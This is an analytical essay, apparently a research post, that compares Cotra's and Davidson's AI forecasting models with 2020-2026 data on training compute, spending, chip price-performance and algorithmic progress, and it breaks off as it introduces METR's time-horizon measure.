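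In 2022 Cotra decided that her figure of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar was about ten times too low. The outcome doesn't support so large a correction. The corrected figure, 4 × 10¹⁸, is above the Grok 4 estimate by about as much as the original was below it, and is much further above the lower estimates. She was right, however, to become less confident about a $1 billion training run by 2025.

The errors may not have cancelled out entirely by luck. If a developer wants its next training run to be ten times bigger than the last, as OpenAI apparently did with GPT-4.5, cheaper computation lets it spend less to reach that size. A forecaster who underestimates FLOP per dollar would then tend to overestimate spending. With only one or two runs as evidence, it is hard to tell this effect from coincidence.

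Davidson's model did worse on the level of training compute. His best-guess scenario implies at most about 8 × 10²⁵ effective FLOP for the end of 2025, and Grok 4 used six times that much physical compute, before counting any gain from better algorithms. Much of the error came from his starting point. He assumed the largest training run so far had used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4, released three months before his report, used about seven times as much. OpenAI had not disclosed the figure.

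### Growth was faster than either model expected

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, which at her prices would buy 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-3, the largest known run of that year, used about a seventh of this. She had assumed that companies were privately training much bigger systems than they published, but no such run has become known. Her forecast for training compute started 0.8 orders of magnitude too high and rose too slowly, and actual compute reached it around 2025.

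| Yearly growth | Cotra, 2020 to 2025 | From GPT-3 to Grok 4 | Epoch AI's trend estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the run | 2.2-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.35-fold to 1.5-fold |
| Physical compute | 2.9-fold | 4.3-fold | 5-fold (range 4 to 6) |

The middle column is based on only two points and depends on the uncertain Grok 4 estimates, while the right-hand column comes from curves fitted to many models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, shows training compute growing fivefold a year since 2020 and training costs growing 3.5-fold. Older estimates of cost growth are lower. A 2024 Epoch AI study of 45 models that were among the ten largest when released found 2.4-fold a year, and *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) found the equivalent of 2.8-fold.

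The 3.5-fold annual growth figure can't describe the cost of the most expensive training run, which is what Cotra forecast. GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and five years of growth at that rate would have led to a run costing about $2.5 billion. The most expensive known run cost a fifth of that. A trend across a group of large models can rise faster than the record cost because less expensive models can catch up with the leader. The record cost grew only slightly faster than Cotra expected, from a lower starting point.

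Her growth rate for chip price-performance was also good. She used a 1.32-fold yearly improvement, and Epoch AI used 1.35-fold in its work on the length of training runs. The 2026 dashboard shows a yearly improvement of 1.49-fold since 2023, adjusted for inflation, but the improvement was uneven. FLOP per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. In early 2024, this part of her forecast would have seemed too optimistic.

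Longer training runs complicate the comparison. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Astral Codex Ten treats this as a third factor that Cotra and Davidson ignored, and multiplies it by growth in spending and in FLOP per dollar to get growth of 3.6-fold a year in physical compute. That works because it defines spending as money spent on chips and data centres. Cotra instead forecast the cost of the whole run. Renting the same chips for twice as long doubles that cost, so multiplying her spending figure by run length would count the extra time twice.

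Epoch AI's growth rates for cost and price-performance account for all of the measured growth in compute. Cost growth of 3.5-fold a year multiplied by price-performance growth of 1.35-fold to 1.49-fold gives 4.7-fold to 5.2-fold. Longer training runs don't need a separate factor because the cost growth already includes them. If runs get 1.4 times longer each year, the hourly cost of the chips in use has to grow only 2.5-fold a year for total cost to grow 3.5-fold.

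So neither model needed a separate term for run length to get the total right, but without one, both leave out the limit on useful run length. Chips and algorithms keep improving while a run is under way, so beyond a certain length, a developer would do better to start later with better ones. Epoch AI puts that length at about nine months and expects the largest runs to reach it around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold growth in compute would drop to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

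A rough estimate suggests that spending on AI chips has grown faster than Davidson assumed. In his simple calculation, world spending doubles about every three years, even after the "wake up" that sends investment surging. According to the Epoch AI dashboard, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. After adjusting for the 1.49-fold annual improvement in computing power per dollar, spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year, doubling about every 16 months.

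### The largest run stopped producing the best model

Cotra used the largest training run as a stand-in for the most capable system anyone could build. That was reasonable for most of the period. Each numbered GPT model took roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* puts a GPT-5 that continued the pattern at 10²⁷ FLOP. But the GPT-5 released in August 2025 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

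The reason has to do with the two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In post-training, developers train it further, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to improve models with much more post-training, and the resulting "reasoning models" could match older ones with roughly a tenth of the pre-training.

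Epoch AI illustrates this with a hypothetical model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training would give about the same performance. The tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could in principle have built a still better model by applying the new methods to one as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a very large model is slow because it requires running the model repeatedly on practice problems, doing many experiments and using a lot of specially made data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI's Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and saw this as "a big disaster".

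Data that Anthropic released in December 2026 fit this account. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, but scored lower on Anthropic's index of general capability (137, compared with 149 for o3).

Like GPT-5, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, even though the compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 0.8 OOMs below Cotra's forecast for 2025. Her forecast was about right for the biggest run but much too high for the typical leading model. In the core equation, any ability that such a model gained without more compute counts as algorithmic progress.

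The strongest evidence for this split came from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had used under 10²⁶ FLOP, in many cases considerably less. These included some models that advanced the frontier. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI development.

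Anthropic's Sam McCandlish later clarified that the figure covers post-training as well as pre-training, so the total with reinforcement learning can't be much larger. But the figure applies to "most" models, which may not include the biggest ones. The commenter Vladimir Nesov points this out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, and guesses that Claude Fable, Anthropic's largest released model, took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov had earlier guessed the same amount for the smaller Opus 4 models and lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

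Kaplan's statement doesn't overturn the comparison with Cotra's 4 × 10²⁶, because that comparison depends on xAI's runs, but it is a reason to trust outside estimates less. Epoch AI had labelled its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, "speculative", and the estimate now looks more likely to be too high than too low. If analysts tend to assume that a very capable model must have taken a very large run, they may also have overestimated training compute at other companies that disclose little. The Grok estimates are less likely to have this problem because they start from hardware and company statements instead of the model's abilities.

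Which compute to count toward a model's training total is also somewhat unclear. Developers can use a large model to write training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should then include the compute that trained the larger one. Including it would raise the totals for some of the efficient models of 2025 and 2026.

### Most of the money goes elsewhere

The final training run is a small part of what a laboratory spends on compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 compute budget, about $5 billion went to research and development, including about $500 million for the final training runs of released models, and $1.8 billion went to running models for customers. Denain and Wu calculate that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax and Z.ai are much smaller Chinese companies that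 had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest of the research and development compute went to experiments, generating data and unreleased models.

These percentages are rough. OpenAI's numbers come from investor documents that included projections for the last quarter of the year, and $2 billion of the $5 billion depends on Epoch AI's guess that the company spreads research costs over two years. The percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run, so the final run's share of the FLOP would be higher.

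The verdict on Cotra's spending forecast depends heavily on which budget we compare it with.

| What is counted | Amount | Compared with $1 billion in 2020 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of Grok 4 | $490 million | −0.4 OOMs |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2025 (projected) | $9 billion | +0.9 OOMs |
| Building one of the largest data centres | $35 billion | +1.4 OOMs |
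| AI capital spending, all companies, 2026 | Approaching $1 trillion | +2.9 OOMs |

Only the first row tests what she forecast. She knew that a project costs more than its final training run, and for the years after 2025 she estimated the run's cost from a company's likely budget for the whole project. The other rows matter because commentators often cite the data-centre boom as proof that she foresaw, or failed to foresee, the scale of investment. The $35 billion is Epoch AI's estimate for the site that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. A data centre like that lasts for years and serves customers as well as researchers. The trillion-dollar figure, also from Epoch AI, covers a whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

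The second row still matters because that $9 billion also pays for algorithmic progress, which Cotra's model treats as independent of spending. In her framework, a laboratory that spends less on its final training run and more on experiments appears to have a spending shortfall and an unexplained jump in algorithmic progress. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025, when its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to $9 billion while its flagship model's final run shrank.

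### A first check on the slowdown after 2025

Cotra expected the compute used in the largest training run to grow 2.9-fold a year until 2025 and 1.9-fold a year after that. This implies a run of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, costing $1.4 billion in 2020 dollars. If Epoch AI's trend of fivefold growth a year had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026.

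Nothing on that scale is publicly known. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run to date, using Epoch AI's database. In July 2026 the record was still at the level Grok 4 had set a year earlier, in the hundreds of millions of dollars and about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Epoch AI's summary of its main findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. If that is correct, the record for 2026 is 0.2 orders of magnitude below Cotra's forecast and 0.7 below the trend. Her forecast of a slowdown has so far been more accurate for 2026 than extrapolating the trend would have been, and if anything she expected too much growth.

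A shortage of chips or money doesn't explain the pause. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At a third of its rated speed, it could perform 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in under three weeks. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing threefold a year.

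Cotra expected slower growth for a different reason. She thought spending would rise quickly to about $1 billion and then be limited by what companies could afford. Instead, developers spent well under $1 billion on any single run, while their total budgets far exceeded that amount, because other uses of compute gave better returns. That kind of slowdown could end quickly if very large runs became worthwhile again. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that they would, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon take up a large part of the compute in a run.

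The next data point may come from a large pre-training run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027. Nesov guesses that it will take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, having previously expected four times as much. Cotra's forecast for 2027 is 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

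## Why was algorithmic progress underestimated?

Cotra's forecast of physical compute in 2025 was close to the outcome, but her forecast of algorithmic progress was far too low. She expected the algorithms of 2025 to be 2.7 to 5.7 times as efficient as those of 2020, depending on the anchor. Algorithmic efficiency for language models is usually estimated to grow about threefold a year, or about 243-fold over five years. That estimate is uncertain, and some of the gain attributed to algorithms comes from better data or is a side effect of using more compute.

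### What Cotra had to go on

Her main evidence came from an OpenAI paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), which measured how much less computation newer networks needed to label photographs as accurately as AlexNet. AlexNet's 2012 results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, had set off the wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown retrained AlexNet, and their version put the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. They then trained later networks until each matched that accuracy, and counted the operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and each pass took half the arithmetic. Across the six networks that held the efficiency record in turn, the compute requirement halved every 16 months.

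Even in this simple design, the measured gain depends on the details of training. If AlexNet had been trained for 62 passes through its data instead of 90, its accuracy would have been almost the same, but the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Reducing the size of the later networks' adjustments more smoothly during training often raised their measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

In a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of her model. The only other systematic study she knew of, from 2013, covered problems such as chess and Go and mostly predated the deep-learning boom. She did not examine it in detail and relied on a second-hand summary, which put the halving times at 13 to 36 months.

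She then slowed the ImageNet rate to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. ImageNet is a narrow problem with a clear score, and many research groups could work on it directly. No transformative model existed to test ideas on, so its training requirement could fall only as a by-product of other work. She also thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged that the size of the adjustment was a judgement and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction.

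Cotra's error came partly from her evidence and partly from her adjustment to it. The ImageNet figure, a halving every 16 months, gives a 13-fold gain in five years. Her caution reduced this by a factor of 2.4 to 5, or 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs. The rest of the error, a factor of 18 between 13 and 243 (about 1.3 OOMs), was already in the ImageNet figure, so her forecast would have been far too low even without the adjustment.

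Hernandez and Brown, her source, also reported a faster rate for translation, where the compute needed to match an older system had fallen 61-fold in three years, halving every six months. Five years at that pace would give about a thousandfold gain. They thought the ImageNet result probably understated progress, because it counted only gains made after AlexNet reached its accuracy, leaving out the advances that first made that accuracy possible. They suggested that these advances might account for a further factor of 100 or more.

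Davidson's forecast was also too low. His doubling time of 2.5 years implies roughly one doubling between his report and the end of 2025. Threefold yearly growth over the same period gives a factor of nearly 16, so his forecast was off by about 0.9 orders of magnitude.

### Later measurements

Researchers have since kept the same definition of progress but changed the task or the method. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used a statistical model to divide the improvement on ImageNet among compute, data and algorithms. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. The interval includes the earlier figure of 16 months, but the central estimate is almost twice as fast on the same dataset. The choice of ImageNet therefore can't be the whole reason the earlier figure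 was low.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on predicting text in standard collections. They started from a scaling law, an equation for how prediction error falls as models and datasets grow, and added a term for the passage of time:

error = A/Nᵅ × e⁻ᵃᵗ + B/Dᵝ × e⁻ᵇᵗ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text and t is the number of years since a starting date. The exponential terms represent algorithmic progress, because they lower the error each year for the same N and D. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the fitted rates *a* and *b* can be converted into a reduction in compute. The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with an estimated 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, which people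 usually round to three.

Text prediction is only a proxy for usefulness, and most individual benchmarks become too easy within a couple of years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where *k* is the gain from more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The three Llama generations individually give fivefold, fourfold and twentyfold a year. With statistical error included, the range runs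 from no progress at all to 50-fold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher figure. It looks at models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The compute required falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a full year, that is a fall of more than 200 million-fold. When commenters on LessWrong raised concerns about inefficient models such as Grok, the MIRI post's author said they preferred the median across capability levels, and noted that levels without those models also showed steep falls.

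Two groups have instead retrained old designs, and both found slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without the main inventions of the period and extrapolated the results to 2023 compute levels. Their revised paper puts the gain since 2012 at 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined a public training recipe from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public dataset from each year, and found a gain of 1.57-fold a year.

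| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Labelling images as well as AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | – |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Labelling images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Capability scores, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold | – |
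| Gundlach and colleagues | Predicting text, extrapolated from small models, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | – |
| Patel and Han | Ten fairly easy benchmarks, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |

The range in the last row is one standard deviation. The other ranges are 95% intervals, except the one for the 2025 benchmark study, which is the widest range across the Llama generations.

The threefold figure has some outside support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares it with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold based on the falling price of using open models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the price-based estimate as 3.22-fold, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75, and warns that it relies on two benchmarks and a small selection of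 models over a short period. The price-based estimate is also weaker support than it looks because it measures the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a range of roughly two- to sixfold.

### Five years of compounding

If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, it increases 243-fold (3⁵) between 2020 and 2025. That is 43 times Cotra's highest figure for the period and 90 times her lowest, so her forecast was too low by 1.6 to 2.0 orders of magnitude (OOMs). At sixfold a year, the increase is 7,776-fold and the error is 3.1 to 3.5 OOMs. Her error on physical compute was about 0.1 OOMs.

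Cotra's caps on algorithmic progress would also be reached much sooner than she expected. At her own rates, progress would not have reached the 100-fold cap on the lifetime and short-horizon anchors until the early 2040s. At threefold a year, it reaches that cap in 4.2 years (2024) and the 1,000-fold cap on the genome and medium-horizon anchors in 6.3 years (2026).

If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would reach the 100-fold cap in about two and a half years and the 1,000-fold cap in under four. By 2025, the total gain would be well past the caps on anchors that together carry 65% of the weight, and close to the 10,000-fold cap on the long-horizon anchor.

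None of this proves that the caps were wrong, because they apply to the compute needed for a transformative model, while the studies measure progress on images, text and benchmarks. But the caps matter for correcting her model. If we change only the halving times and leave the caps in place, algorithmic progress on two of the anchors stops in 2024 and does not resume by 2100.

Epoch AI provides a fairly direct check on these five years by comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. The two used about the same training compute, but the newer one does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI estimates a gain of two- to fivefold a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with compute in other GPT models. Over five years, that is between 32-fold and about 3,100-fold. Even the low end is more than five times Cotra's highest figure, though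 one test and one pair of models are limited evidence.

The statistical studies have a problem that more data of the same kind won't fix. Ho and colleagues assumed in their 2024 study that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time, which is false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they need to reach the same capability. If the developers with the best algorithms also tend to have the most compute, it is hard to tell which produced the improvement. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the study's estimate. Anson Ho, first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, concedes in the Epoch AI article that this objection is potentially devastating. His best guess is still tenfold a year including post-training,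 with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

### Harder tasks and bigger models

Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's underestimate to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2020, and researchers had already found most of the ways to do it with less compute. Frontier models work on hard tasks, where much more improvement is still possible.

The numbers she was using only partly support this. When Hernandez and Brown raised the target accuracy on ImageNet from AlexNet's level to that of ResNet-50, a much better network, the halving time barely changed, from 16 months to 17. It was much shorter for translation, but that figure compares just two systems, and the newer one is the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which nearly all language models are now based. Progress is bound to look fast over a three-year window that ends with such a breakthrough.

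Gundlach and colleagues offer a better explanation. They compared Transformers with the LSTM, the older design for processing text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Because the stricter target also takes more compute to reach, "harder task" and "bigger model" may describe the same effect, which is that the newer design's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

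Suppose the old design's error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ and the new design's in proportion to C⁻ᵇ, where C is training compute, *b* is larger than *a*, and the two designs perform equally well at C = 1. The old design then needs C^(b/a) compute to match the new design trained with C. The saving is C^(b/a − 1), which grows with C. If b/a is 1.4, the saving is 2.5-fold for a run of size 10, 6.3-fold at 100 and 16-fold at 1,000. The saving can therefore grow from 2.5-fold to 16-fold without any new invention, as long as developers train bigger models.

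This is a problem for the core equation, which assumes that efficiency depends only on the year. If efficiency also depends on the size of the training run, the equation's three factors are no longer separate, and measurements of algorithmic progress at the frontier partly count compute growth a second time. The equation can still describe the past, but it becomes unreliable if compute grows at a different rate than it did then, because measured algorithmic progress would also change.

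Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct is of this kind. Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain at the compute levels of 2023, and rebalancing model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. The many smaller improvements since 2012 together gave only a 2.6-fold gain.

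The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

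Cotra's forecast should be measured from the algorithms of 2020, when Transformers were already standard. Dividing the reconstruction's total gain of 3,360-fold by the 352-fold gain from switching to Transformers leaves about 9.5-fold for everything else, and some of that also came before 2020. By this estimate, improvements in design and training methods between 2020 and 2023 gave a gain of less than tenfold, not far above the 5.7-fold that Cotra assumed over five years. The threefold rate is an average over a period that includes the switch to Transformers, so it may not apply to later years.

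I would not rely too heavily on this reconstruction, because its largest models had 29 million parameters and it extrapolates its result across several orders of magnitude of compute.

 

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. They tried versions of their equation in which the scaling exponents change over time, and these fit the data almost as well as the version they chose. They also found no slowdown after the Transformer appeared. Epoch AI points out that gains that appear only with more compute can't explain why models improved a good deal in the year before its article, when training compute hardly grew.

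### Data, post-training and time to think

Better training data may help explain why forecasters underestimated algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data, though he thinks architectures and training methods have begun to contribute more. The 2024 study can't separate the effects of data and algorithms, because an improvement in either could let a model learn more from each word.

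Patel and Han tested the effects of data and recipes by training models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP on every combination of seven recipes and seven datasets. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Over that period, datasets grew from about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages recommended by Reddit users to far larger collections, which developers filter with classifiers trained to recognise useful text. Changing data and recipes together cut compute about 15-fold, well below the 44-fold expected from multiplying the separate gains.

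The recipes alone improved 1.24-fold a year, or 2.9-fold over five years, which is inside Cotra's range. But this experiment probably misses much of the progress at the frontier. Many recipe changes mattered because they made very large runs possible, so they don't help small runs. The data gains might shrink with scale, since a large model can learn from text that is of little use to a small one. The datasets also left out text written by other models and material that companies commissioned from experts.

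Training on text from other models again raises the question of whose training compute to count. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. If we count only the small model's training, this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency, but the developer could not have made it without the large model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but does much less to produce new ones, which is what Cotra was forecasting. In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues exclude models known to be distilled and still find that efficiency grew sixfold a year.

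Including post-training raises the estimates of algorithmic progress. The threefold annual figure excludes it, but it produced much of the improvement after 2024. According to figures Kaplan published, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have about the same pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's capability index and o1 scores 142.5. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A study based on text prediction would have recorded almost no progress in either case. Reasoning methods also gave a tenfold saving in pre-training, and multiplying the threefold annual trend by that saving would raise the five-year gain from 243-fold to about 2,400-fold.

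Some of that saving comes from using much more compute each time the model runs, because reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Whether this counts as algorithmic progress depends on the forecast. Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, so replacing training compute with run-time compute lowers the requirement. Davidson also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of the workers it replaces, so in his model the extra run-time compute offsets part of the saving.

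### How large was the error?

The table applies the different definitions to 2020–2025. The third row multiplies the small-scale result by the roughly tenfold gain from reasoning, which assumes the two are independent.

| What counts as algorithmic progress | Five-year gain | Cotra's forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipes only, small models (1.24-fold a year) | 2.9-fold | Nothing (−0.3 to 0.0 OOMs) |
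| Recipes and public data, small models (1.57-fold) | 9.5-fold | 0.2 to 0.5 OOMs |
| Recipes, public data and reasoning | 95-fold | 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs |
| Language-model pre-training trend (3-fold) | 243-fold | 1.6 to 2.0 OOMs |
| Combined benchmarks (6-fold) | 7,776-fold | 3.1 to 3.5 OOMs |

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress is accurate only on the narrowest definition, which doesn't fit her model. The model has no separate term for data or post-training, so algorithmic efficiency has to include the gains from both. On the broader definitions that the model requires, her forecast was too low by at least one order of magnitude, unless the small-scale results also hold at the frontier and reasoning is worth much less than it appears to be.

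The upper end is much harder to estimate. Raising the rate from threefold to sixfold a year adds 1.5 orders of magnitude over five years, nearly as much as the whole error at the lower rate. The choice between the two rates depends largely on how steeply twelve Llama models improve with compute.

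## Did AI abilities arrive when the models implied?

Neither Cotra nor Davidson predicted how well the systems of 2025 would write software or answer exam questions, so benchmark scores can't directly test their models. But we can check some of what the models imply about ability. Each of Cotra's anchors gives an amount of compute that should be enough for transformative AI, and the largest training runs have now passed the smallest of those amounts. Davidson's model gives a date by which AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and there is now some evidence of how close AI has come to that level.

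### The anchors that AI has passed

The largest training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ physical FLOP. If algorithms became 243 times as efficient between 2020 and 2025, matching that run with 2020 algorithms would have taken

5 × 10²⁶ × 243 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This total, about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, is 12 times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ and about 1/80 of the short-horizon anchor's 10³¹. The other anchors are at least 4 orders of magnitude away from it. With the measured inputs, Grok 3 passed the lifetime median in early 2025, whereas with Cotra's own inputs the largest run would have passed it around 2028.

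The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic gain, 2020 to 2025 | Effective compute in 2025 (FLOP) | Against the lifetime median | Against the short-horizon median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast (2.7-fold for the lifetime anchor, 3.2-fold for the short-horizon anchor) | 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ | −0.9 OOMs | −3.8 OOMs |
| Small-model experiments (9.5-fold) | 5 × 10²⁷ | −0.3 | −3.3 |
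| Pre-training trend (243-fold) | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| The same, with a tenfold gain from reasoning | 1.2 × 10³⁰ | +2.1 | −0.9 |
| Sixfold a year (7,776-fold) | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | +2.6 | −0.4 |

At sixfold a year, a run the size of Grok 4 with the algorithms of mid-2026 would pass the short-horizon median too.

Multiplying the compute of Grok 4, the largest run, by the average algorithmic gain probably overstates its effective compute, because xAI did not have the best algorithms. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with about a fifth of the compute. If the 243-fold gain applies to GPT-5, Grok 4's gain was about 50-fold and its effective compute was 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still above the lifetime median.

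No model released in 2025 was transformative in Cotra's sense, which is evidence against low compute requirements. Cotra used a similar argument in 2020 to rule out requirements below 10²³ FLOP. To apply it here, we delete the part of each anchor's distribution below the compute already used and scale up the rest to add to 100%. The result depends on how wide the distributions are. For illustration, the next table assumes that each is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, though Cotra's actual curves have different shapes.

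| Anchor | Cotra's weight | After 2025, algorithms threefold a year | After 2025, algorithms sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 18% | 14% |
| Genome | 10% | 11% | 11% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 16% | 18% |
| Evolution | 10% | 11% | 12% |
| None of these is enough | 10% | 11% | 12% |

(Rounding keeps the last two columns from adding to exactly 100%.)

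At threefold growth a year, this removes only 7% of Cotra's total probability, about half of it from the lifetime anchor. At sixfold growth, it removes 14%, mostly from the short-horizon anchor. Neither rate changes the centre of the forecast much. Astral Codex Ten notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely move Cotra's estimates.

Taken alone, this update raises the expected requirement and makes the forecast later, even though AI improved faster than Cotra expected during this period. This happens because her model includes only one outcome, the arrival of transformative AI, so a system that does a week of a programmer's work counts the same as one that can do nothing. To use evidence of partial success, we need a measure of AI progress.

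### Measuring ability in human working time

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

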